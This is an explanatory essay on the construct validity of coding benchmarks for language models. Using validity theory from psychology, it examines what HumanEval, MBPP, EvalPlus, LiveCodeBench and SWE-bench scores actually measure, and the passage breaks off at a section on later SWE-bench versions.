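# Construct validity of coding benchmarks: what scores labelled "coding ability" measure

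## What construct validity means for a coding benchmark

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies run language models on the tasks and report the share each model gets right. The score often carries a broad label, such as "coding" or "software engineering", and readers take it as a measure of how well the model programs in general. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation. The term comes from psychology, where testers had the same difficulty measuring intelligence, anxiety and other properties that nobody can observe directly.

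### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts to compare methods and treats as representing some task or ability. Anyone can inspect the dataset and the metric, but the claim that they represent an ability needs a supporting argument.

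The dataset in a coding benchmark is a sample of tasks. A task may ask for a single function, or it may supply a whole codebase and a bug report, as in the widely used SWE-bench. The number of tasks ranges from 34 to 1,865 across the nine benchmarks examined in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph et al., 2026), all of which appear in the developers' own reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

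A model attempts these tasks through a harness, which is ordinary software that passes it the task description, gives it tools such as a file editor and a command line, and collects the code it produces. The score therefore describes the model and harness together, even where a chart shows only the model's name.

Most coding benchmarks then grade the submitted code with hidden tests, which are short programs that the model does not see. The tests run the code and check what it does. A task counts as 1 if the submission meets the acceptance criteria and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the average of these values, so a model that passes *k* of *n* tasks scores *k*/*n*. Seven of the eight benchmarks whose metrics Berndt and colleagues could analyse report a pass rate, and two of them add a rubric for qualities that tests do not catch easily, such as maintainability. A leaderboard then ranks the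 models by score.

A plain pass rate discards much of the information about how good the code is. A submission that fails one test out of forty gets the same zero as one that does not run, and working code gets full marks even if no colleague would want to maintain it.

### From a score to a construct

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Coding ability fits this definition if "people" is replaced with "models".

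Many uses of a test do not require a construct. In one of their examples, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. A test may also be a work sample, where the recorded behaviour can itself be what matters. A firm that wants bugs fixed in one Python library can test a model on bugs from that library and use the pass rate more or less as it is. Labelling the score "coding ability" does require a construct, because the score then has to represent something the tests did not observe.

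Cronbach and Meehl use an example to show what evidence would support such a claim. Scores on some test X have a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation, and 0 is no linear relation.) The correlation itself is not in dispute, but if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it might instead measure, for instance, academic ambition. The tester then needs more evidence. In the example, X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition a poor explanation.

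On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its whole web of relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. People who have different networks in mind cannot settle an argument by pointing to data. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not. "Coding ability" has the same problem, because a competitive programmer and someone who maintains a fifteen-year-old payroll system may both use the phrase but would not accept the same test.

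Cronbach and Meehl also thought it a mistake to ask simply whether a test is valid. Validity comes in degrees, and sometimes one can put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, a tentative lower bound for the creative share is 36%. On these estimates, the creative share lies between 36% and 84%.

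### Two ways to fail

Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as one overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. It names two major threats to validity.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow for its label. For example, a benchmark called "software engineering" might consist entirely of tasks that ask for a short Python function. A model could pass 96% of them and still be very bad at navigating a large codebase, because none of the tasks test that skill.

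Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Suppose two models write equally good code, enough to pass 80 of 100 tasks, but the grader accepts only one exact file format. If one model gets the format wrong in ten of its 80 good answers, it scores 70. Repeating the run may well reproduce the gap, even though it has nothing to do with the quality of the code. Repetition does not fix underrepresentation either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while systematically under-covering its target.

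The file format is a case of what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. There is also irrelevant easiness, as when a musician gets too high a mark on a sight-reading exam because she already knows the piece by heart. The same can happen when a model has seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which is called contamination. But practice does not necessarily spoil a test. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, say that a test still measures something worth having if coaching raises both a pupil's scores and their schoolwork, but that coaching that raises only the scores shows the test is a poor measure. The same check would suit a model trained heavily on benchmark-like problems.

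Which influences are irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits that this can be contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, a bug report so vague that the model has to guess what the user wanted adds noise to a test of writing correct code, but handling such reports is arguably part of software engineering. We therefore have to know what a benchmark is for before we can decide whether vague reports belong in it.

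### Kinds of evidence

Validity research distinguishes several kinds of evidence, five of which recur in the literature on benchmarks. Face validity concerns whether the tasks look like plausible instances of the construct. Content validity concerns whether they cover all its important parts. Convergent evidence shows that scores correlate with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that scores stay distinct from measures of different constructs. A coding score that tracked a general-knowledge quiz as closely as other coding tests would be suspect. Predictive evidence shows that scores predict later results that the construct should affect, such as whether a project accepts the model's code.

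Many benchmark papers offer little or no evidence of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any such evidence, and some of it was modest, such as the observation that the tasks came from real programming. In 35.2% of the articles, the results were compared with those of benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These figures cover every kind of language-model benchmark; code generation made up 5.7% of the sample.

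### The chain from passes to a purchase

Kane (1990) complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the literature covered at length how to collect evidence but gave much less guidance on what to collect in a specific case. He proposed basing that choice on the proposed interpretation of the score. This means writing out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion, then identifying what each one assumes.

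*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts this account to machine learning with the formula *M* ∧ *A* → *I*. The measurements *M* lead to the inference *I* only in combination with the assumptions *A*, and validation consists of supporting *A*. Suppose, for example, that a model passes 70 of 100 benchmark tasks, and a company is considering buying access to it for its programmers.

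Even the count of 70 depends on the assumption that a pass means the model did the task. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains that Kane's later framework treats this scoring step as a separate inference. For a coding benchmark, evidence for that inference would come from people reading a sample of the submissions for wrong solutions that passed and right ones that failed.

Evaluators use the observed passes to infer an expected score on similar tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this inference. The tasks must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. With a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), here √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval runs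 from roughly 61% to 79%, so another model that passes 75 tasks may be no better. If many of the tasks come from the same few codebases, they will resemble one another, and the real uncertainty is likely to be larger.

The evidence for this step is an account of where the tasks came from, a check for contamination and, best of all, a new set of tasks made the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an example from computer vision, in which Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their ranking.

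The next inference, from similar tasks to the broader ability, is by far the largest. It needs empirical support, meaning that the model should do comparably well on other benchmarks, with other programming languages, kinds of task and metrics. It also needs conceptual support, which means that the tasks must capture what the ability involves and the metric must capture what it means to succeed. ImageNet again shows how a metric can fail to do this. Its contest counted an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses. "Miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore got full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while a list that included two other breeds of schnauzer could score nothing. For an ability that is supposed to lie inside a language model and explain its performance, Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory of what the ability is and how it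 relates to others. They concede that psychologists have found it hard to supply such theories for human abilities.

The last step is the decision to buy. A model may have the ability and still be the wrong purchase because it is slow, expensive, or prone to rare but serious mistakes. The evidence for this step concerns costs and benefits in the buyer's own setting, so a trial on the company's own code would be more useful here than a more precise leaderboard score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that supporting what a score means and supporting how people use it are separate concerns, and that theorists have confused matters by calling both "validity". Messick would keep them together. The terminology matters little to the buyer, who needs evidence beyond the score either way.

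Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion can fail too, however sound the others are, so the weakest inference needs the most scrutiny. The usual remedy is to claim less. For example, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates are weak evidence of error rates on image classification in general, but that the *ranking* of models based on the same data carries over to other image tests quite well.

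This is why validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A score of 70 out of 100 may be good grounds for concluding that a model solves roughly 70% of similar tasks, but poor grounds for concluding that it can do a junior developer's job. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues disagree, holding that validity is a property of the test itself, which is valid if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible because one concerns what validity is and the other concerns how to establish it. The question of how to establish validity is more pressing for someone reading a leaderboard.

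### Can a finite dataset stand for a general ability?

Raji and colleagues think that no dataset can support the step to a general ability. They illustrate this with a 1974 Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the last door Grover reaches is marked "Everything Else" and leads outdoors.

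Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" have the same problem as the museum, because any dataset is finite and made by particular people from particular material, while the ability in the label has no such limits. Their examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a suite of English-language tests, neither of which concerns code. GLUE's makers began with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The eight or nine remaining tasks did not systematically map the skills that understanding requires. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues think a larger dataset would have the same problem. They would use benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and study broad abilities by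 other means, such as error analysis and purpose-built test suites.

Every test is finite, so having a limited number of tasks does not by itself make a coding benchmark invalid. A driving test covers a few miles of road, and an opinion poll reaches a thousand people out of millions. Cronbach and Meehl describe test items as a sample from a universe that interests the tester, and Bean and colleagues say much the same of benchmark items. A benchmark's validity depends on whether its sample of tasks supports the inference drawn from it.

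The finite size of a benchmark is less of a problem than how its tasks are chosen. A pollster can draw voters at random from a nearly complete list, but there is no such list of coding tasks. Nobody can draw a representative sample from a set of tasks that nobody has defined, and in practice few benchmark makers come close to doing so. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from easily available datasets, and 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. Choosing items for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that suit mental arithmetic, so a good score on them does not predict performance on larger numbers.

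Cronbach and Meehl write that sampling can establish a test's validity only where people accept the universe of items as defining what the test measures. Otherwise, the tester has to use construct validation, which involves correlations, predictions and attempts to rule out rival explanations. So Raji and colleagues are right that no dataset, whatever its size, can demonstrate a general ability by itself, but a dataset's scores could still form part of a wider case for one.

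*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further, concluding that the systematic lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This conclusion does not separate invalid benchmarks from unvalidated ones, which may still measure what they are labelled as measuring. Berndt and colleagues say that the threats they identify do not show any of their nine benchmarks to be invalid. They found an explicit statement of what the benchmark was meant to measure for only two of the eight benchmarks whose target they could analyse, and had to infer the construct from the tasks for the other six.

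## What short self-contained programming problems test

HumanEval is an early benchmark whose makers stated what they meant it to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems that are self-contained, meaning that each prompt includes everything needed to solve the problem.

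### One problem and eight answers

The model receives a Python function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, and its docstring, which describes in English what the function should do. It has to write the rest of the function. In one problem, the signature is `is_prime(n)` and the docstring begins "Return true if a given number is prime, and false otherwise." Seven examples follow, including that the function should return True for 101 and False for 6 and 1.

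Chen and colleagues print eight answers from the largest Codex model to a problem that asks whether a number is prime. Three passed the tests. One of the five failures was only a placeholder comment. The other four searched for a divisor between 2 and *n* and returned True if they found none, so they wrongly return True for 1, even though the prompt includes that case as an example.

One of the three passing answers has a similar bug. It treats 1 as a special case but returns True for 0 and for negative numbers, so the tests evidently do not include those inputs. HumanEval averages only 7.7 tests per problem.

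A competent programmer could write an `is_prime` function in a few minutes. Doing so requires understanding a short description, remembering or devising a small algorithm, and taking care with edge cases. It does not involve reading anyone else's code or interpreting a vague request.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, including solutions to many existing exercises. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee the problems were new, and writing a function that checks for primes is a common exercise.

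### Why HumanEval runs the code

Earlier evaluations often compared a model's code with a reference solution as text. BLEU, a common metric from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that two programs can do the same thing with completely different variable names.

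The answers to `is_prime` show that similar text is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct. One passing answer tries every possible divisor in a loop, while another rules out even numbers and then checks odd divisors up to the square root in a single line. The two share little text, but the first differs from some failed answers in little more than the lines that deal with 1.

Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's answers to four randomly chosen problems. The scores of working and broken programs overlapped considerably, so a higher BLEU score did not reliably indicate working code. The researchers also argued that programmers judge code by running tests, and that projects usually require new code to pass them.

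Scoring answers by running the code removes one source of construct-irrelevant variance (how closely they resemble one person's solution), but it makes the score depend on how good the tests are.

### What pass@k counts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. HumanEval's metric, pass@*k*, estimates the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. For each problem, the evaluators generate *n* answers and count the number *c* that pass all the tests. They then calculate

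pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and average the result over all problems. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The denominator therefore counts every possible group of *k* answers, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. If there are fewer than *k* failures, no such group exists and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and three pass, so *n* = 10 and *c* = 3. For *k* = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

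A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, gives only 0.83 for *k* = 5. Chen and colleagues show that it is too low on average. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Any group of *k* answers from the *n* is a set of *k* independent attempts, so the share of groups in which every answer fails equals this probability on average. The simpler formula instead estimates the failure rate as 1 − *c*/*n* and raises that estimate to the power *k*. Overestimates of the failure rate then raise the result more than equal underestimates lower it, so on average the formula overstates the chance that all *k* attempts fail.

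The figures 0.30 and 0.92 are both calculated from the same ten answers. The first estimates how often a single answer works, and the second estimates how often at least one of five does. Someone still has to find the working answer among the five, and Chen and colleagues compare the second measure to having an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best answer.

Scores from repeated sampling depend heavily on having tests to pick out a working answer. In "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each. With 100 answers per problem, at least one worked for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, solved only 44.5%. The paper defends repeated sampling as a rough imitation of how programmers try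 things and fix bugs. That is reasonable where good tests already exist, but someone using autocomplete normally has none.

The choice of *k* can remove a difference between models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports HumanEval scores of 69.4% for ChatGPT and 52.0% for the open model CodeLlama-34B at *k* = 1, but 94.0% and 95.0% at *k* = 100.

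### What the makers claimed

Chen and colleagues say that HumanEval measures functional correctness in "synthesizing programs from docstrings". They compare some of the problems to simple software interview questions. They write that coding involves "much more than synthesizing code from docstrings", such as finding and fixing bugs, and that engineers also spend time conferring with colleagues and writing design specifications. In one place they describe the dataset more broadly, offering it to others for measuring models' "problem-solving capabilities".

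"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also reports a test of how well Codex combines simple steps, which the main score does not show. The test took 13 simple string operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and used docstrings that chained several together. Each additional operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. A person who can chain two such operations can normally chain five, so an interviewer may reasonably infer a good deal from a small exercise, but that inference failed for Codex. Although today's models are far stronger, whether small exercises predict larger work still has to be established for models and cannot be assumed from experience with people.

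The name "HumanEval" does not describe any of this. "Human" presumably refers to the people who wrote the problems, since the paper introduces the benchmark under the heading "Hand-Written Evaluation Set". Humans do not grade the code, and the score does not compare models with human programmers, though a reader could easily infer either from the name.

Later descriptions were often broader than the original one. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls HumanEval the primary benchmark for evaluating "coding capabilities". Anthropic listed the test as "coding proficiency (HumanEval)" when it launched its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.5 Sonnet to raise bar for model intelligence* (2024) equates the label with the test in the phrase "coding proficiency, known as HumanEval".

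The narrower description would have fitted in the same space. Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GitHub Copilot* (2024) described HumanEval as testing the ability to write correct Python functions from natural-language descriptions, which is very close to what HumanEval's makers had claimed.

### MBPP and the wording of problems

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced a similar benchmark from Google, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a reference solution and three tests. Half of the reference solutions have five lines or fewer. In a random sample of 100 tasks, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists (a task could be both), while only 2% centred on data structures other than lists and strings.

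Each MBPP prompt includes all three of the problem's tests, so a model could in principle write code that merely returns the expected outputs. Austin and colleagues checked for this with additional tests and found that solutions generally passed them, with occasional exceptions.

Unclear wording mattered more. One task asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" without saying what counts as a square. The researchers edited 426 tasks to give them clearer descriptions and conventional function signatures. On 100 tasks in both versions, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79%. If the test is meant to measure writing code to a clear specification, those 16 points reflect flaws in the questions.

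### What later benchmarks repaired

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to fix HumanEval's tests. It has ChatGPT write about 30 varied inputs for each problem, then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It compares the output of the tested model's code with that of a reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original by their count.

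The new tests caught errors the old ones missed. Problem 58 asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. The code passed the original tests because the small examples happened to come out in the right order.

Eighteen of HumanEval's reference solutions also had defects. The one for problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December.

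Almost all scores fell on HumanEval+, and some rankings changed. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. ChatGPT led the open model Phind-CodeLlama 73.2% to 71.3% on the original tests but trailed it 63.4% to 67.1% on the new ones. In Kane's terms, EvalPlus strengthened the scoring inference, because a pass became much better evidence that the function works. It did not strengthen the inference to broader ability, because the 164 tasks stayed the same.

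For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each problem's date. Evaluators can guard against contamination by testing a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. The problems are also more varied than HumanEval's and often harder.

The benchmark has four kinds of task. A model has to write a program from a description, repair its own faulty program after seeing the error, predict what a given program will output, and work out the correct output for a test case from the problem description alone. This range reduces construct underrepresentation, since understanding and debugging code are part of programming.

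Scores on the four kinds of task correlated strongly across models, at 0.88 or higher for every pair. Some of this agreement comes from the design, which weakens it as convergent evidence. All four kinds of task draw on the same pool of contest problems. The highest correlation, 0.98, is between writing programs and repairing them, and these two scores overlap because the repair score also counts every problem the model solved on its first attempt.

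Jain and colleagues also narrowed the content by leaving out problems with images and problems that accept several correct answers, because these are hard to grade by comparing outputs. They left out the hardest problems too, on which nearly every model of the time would have scored zero. These choices make sense for automatic grading, but much of software design is choosing among several acceptable answers.

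LiveCodeBench acknowledges that it covers only Python and contest problems, and warns that it may not represent the "most general" notion of programming capability. It recommends adding tests from the specific field where a model will be used. Even so, *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) credits it with "a holistic view of coding capability" just before noting the restriction to Python, which the Multi-LCB benchmark removes.

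### Where these tests stand in 2026

The first Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval in 2021. CodeSOTA's *HumanEval* page now lists a best score of about 99% and marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the top models. Even before then, small differences between scores were doubtful evidence because the test has only 164 problems. For example, SiliconANGLE reported a score of 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the problems are independent, the standard error at that score is about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 96%.

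The top scores on LiveCodeBench are also high and close together. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page shows Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.52%, and the top three models are about one point apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

The public version has also lost some of its distinctive features. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest release as of July 2026 contains 1,055 problems, none later than April 2025, so it offers no unseen problems for a model whose training data extends beyond that date. The public leaderboard now accepts results only for writing programs from descriptions, not for the other three kinds of task.

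Researchers still use short problems to test new methods. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues observe in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) that studies of general methods for further training often rely on HumanEval and similar tests, although such tasks "only weakly resemble real-world software development".

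Short problems are still useful for checking changes to small models, because they take little compute to run and a sharp fall in the score is a good sign that something has gone wrong. A model that cannot write `is_prime` is also unlikely to manage a large codebase. But nearly every leading model can now write it, and these models still differ in how well they handle larger work.

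## What fixing reported issues in a codebase tests

SWE-bench tests whether a model can change an existing program so that a reported problem goes away. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected in *SWE-bench* that benchmarks such as HumanEval consist mostly of self-contained problems that can be solved in a few lines. Fixing a real bug can mean searching a large codebase and working out how functions in different files affect one another.

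The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and develop it together. Each project keeps its code in a repository. Users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer with a solution proposes it in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

### One task from report to verdict

The task sphinx-8713 comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for software. In the reported issue, Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting was on. The person who reported it pointed to the code that seemed responsible and included examples that reproduce the error.

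For each task, the evaluators restore the repository to its state just before the human fix. The restored Sphinx repository averages about 1,500 files and 423,000 lines of code. The model receives the code and the issue text and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. It does not see the human solution, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it.

Jimenez and colleagues describe an attempt by SWE-Llama, an open model that they had trained for such tasks. They gave it the files that the human programmer had edited, so it didn't have to search for them. Today's models usually do that search themselves, with tools that the harness provides. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting was always on, whereas the gold patch checks whether it is.

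To grade a patch, the evaluators add the tests from the original pull request and run two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the model solved the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix, so they check whether the model broke something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, all from test files that the original pull request changed.

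SWE-Llama's patch failed a Sphinx test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. A task counts as unresolved if even one test in either group fails.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They chose popular projects because these tend to be well maintained, with clear guidelines and thorough tests. This choice left out neglected and undocumented code, as well as companies' private code.

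They then kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. This removed proposals the maintainers had rejected, work not linked to an issue, and changes without tests, such as many documentation edits.

SWE-bench ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept a task only if the code installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. This normally excludes work that reorganises code without changing what it does. SWE-bench also dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class that the human fix had introduced, because a model could hardly guess its name. That is fair to the model, but it removes a good deal of design work, since programmers who add a large feature usually have to invent new functions and decide how other code will call them. After these checks, 2,294 tasks remained.

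OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the next filter, in which 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Including those with other problems, 68.3% of the tasks were removed. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI chose 500, keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible and drawing the rest at random.

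One of OpenAI's examples of a bad task shows the kind of work this filter removes. A user had noticed that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is being phased out, worded exactly as the project's developers had agreed in a discussion the model cannot see. Failing a model for not guessing that wording would be unreasonable, but deciding what to do about the setting was a large part of the job, and a benchmark without such tasks does not test that kind of decision.

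The review also shifted the benchmark towards short tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original tasks, compared with over 90% of those in Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, and the easier mix of tasks could explain some of the rise. However, OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests that reviewers removed many tasks that were impossible rather than just long. Verified is therefore a better test of fixing clearly described problems but less representative of the problems programmers receive.

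### What the 500 tasks contain

Brand and Denain (2025) analysed the benchmark's composition for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, compared with 37% of the original set. Five of the twelve repositories account for over 80% of the tasks. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and a few are about twelve years old.

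The reviewers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks more than four hours. The gold patches change an average of five lines in the shortest category and 14 in the next. The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and the engineers may not have known the code.

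Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour. They also cite an analysis by Amazon, which found that 78% of the fixes change only functions and not the larger structures called classes.

A report about Django shows how small a task can be. Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* pointed out that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The cause was a `$` at the end of a search pattern, which in Python also allows a final line break. The report names the file and supplies a corrected pattern. The eventual fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places. This issue became the SWE-bench task django-11099, which appears in a dataset on Hugging Face.

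Some researchers call fixes suggested in bug reports "solution leaks" and consider them a flaw. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. The suggestions are realistic, but a model that can copy a fix from the report has shown less skill at diagnosis than one that had to find the cause.

### What else the job involves

The history of the Django report also shows how much other work went into those two edits. Someone accepted the report as a bug. A contributor wrote a patch, and a reviewer noticed that its tests did not cover a line break at the start of a username. The contributor then checked how the pattern behaved in that case and found that half of Grosse's suggested change was unnecessary. The model starts with a report that the project has already accepted, and its code has to pass tests that other people have written and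 reviewed.

In larger projects, even more of the work falls outside the task. Engineers have to find out what users need, but a model working on SWE-bench has only the issue text and nobody to ask. They also have to design the structure of new systems, whereas these codebases already have a structure and a five-line fix rarely requires changing it. Engineers review their colleagues' code too, which is not part of the benchmark.

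Fixing bugs is a form of maintenance, but SWE-bench tests each fix on its own, right after the model writes it. A patch that makes later changes harder can therefore score the same as one that makes them easier. Berndt and colleagues warn that passing tests does not show that an agent can understand requirements, design architectures, review code or maintain existing systems.

Raykar makes a similar point from a programmer's perspective in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* Raykar sees most of the valuable work as agreeing on a good specification with the people responsible for the product, turning it into useful interfaces, and writing secure, maintainable code. Leaving this work out is construct underrepresentation if the score is labelled "software engineering", but it matters much less if the label is "issue resolution in Python libraries".

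### Epoch AI's case for the benchmark

Despite these limits, Brand and Denain considered SWE-bench Verified "much more realistic" as a test of coding agents than benchmarks of isolated puzzles. Its problems come from people who were using the software. A model has to find the relevant code in a large repository and use tools to change it, much as it would in a commercial coding assistant such as Cursor or Claude Code. The maintainers had also accepted a human solution to every problem, so someone had thought each one worth solving.

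They concluded that scores near the maximum would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. This is much narrower than software engineering as a whole, but companies still pay people to do it. No HumanEval score could support this conclusion, because HumanEval has no repository to search and no existing behaviour to preserve.

Scores on realistic tasks can still be unreliable, because the tests can be faulty and models may have seen the solutions in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

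### What the makers claimed

Jimenez and colleagues ask a model to write a change that resolves one reported issue and passes "tests related to the issue". The question in their subtitle is only whether language models can resolve real GitHub issues. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the benchmark's issues.

The abstract also makes a much broader claim, that advances on SWE-bench are steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". The conclusion calls the benchmark "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments". A model that fixes more bugs is more practical for people who have bugs to fix. But intelligence is a different construct, and a pass rate alone cannot show whether the model is also more intelligent.

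The paper's brief discussion of limitations says that all the tasks are in Python and that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, because models' solutions are often "less comprehensive, efficient, or readable" than human ones. It does not discuss requirements, design or review.

In its announcement, OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified as a more reliable test of solving real software issues, but also says that the original benchmark underestimated models' "autonomous software engineering capabilities". OpenAI wanted the scores for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, which bases a model's risk rating partly on its ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided. Impossible tasks are a serious problem for that purpose because they make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI cautions that SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of what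 the rating concerns and that other evaluations have to supplement it.

### What the later versions widened

Later versions of SWE-bench added languages, kinds of software and larger changes.

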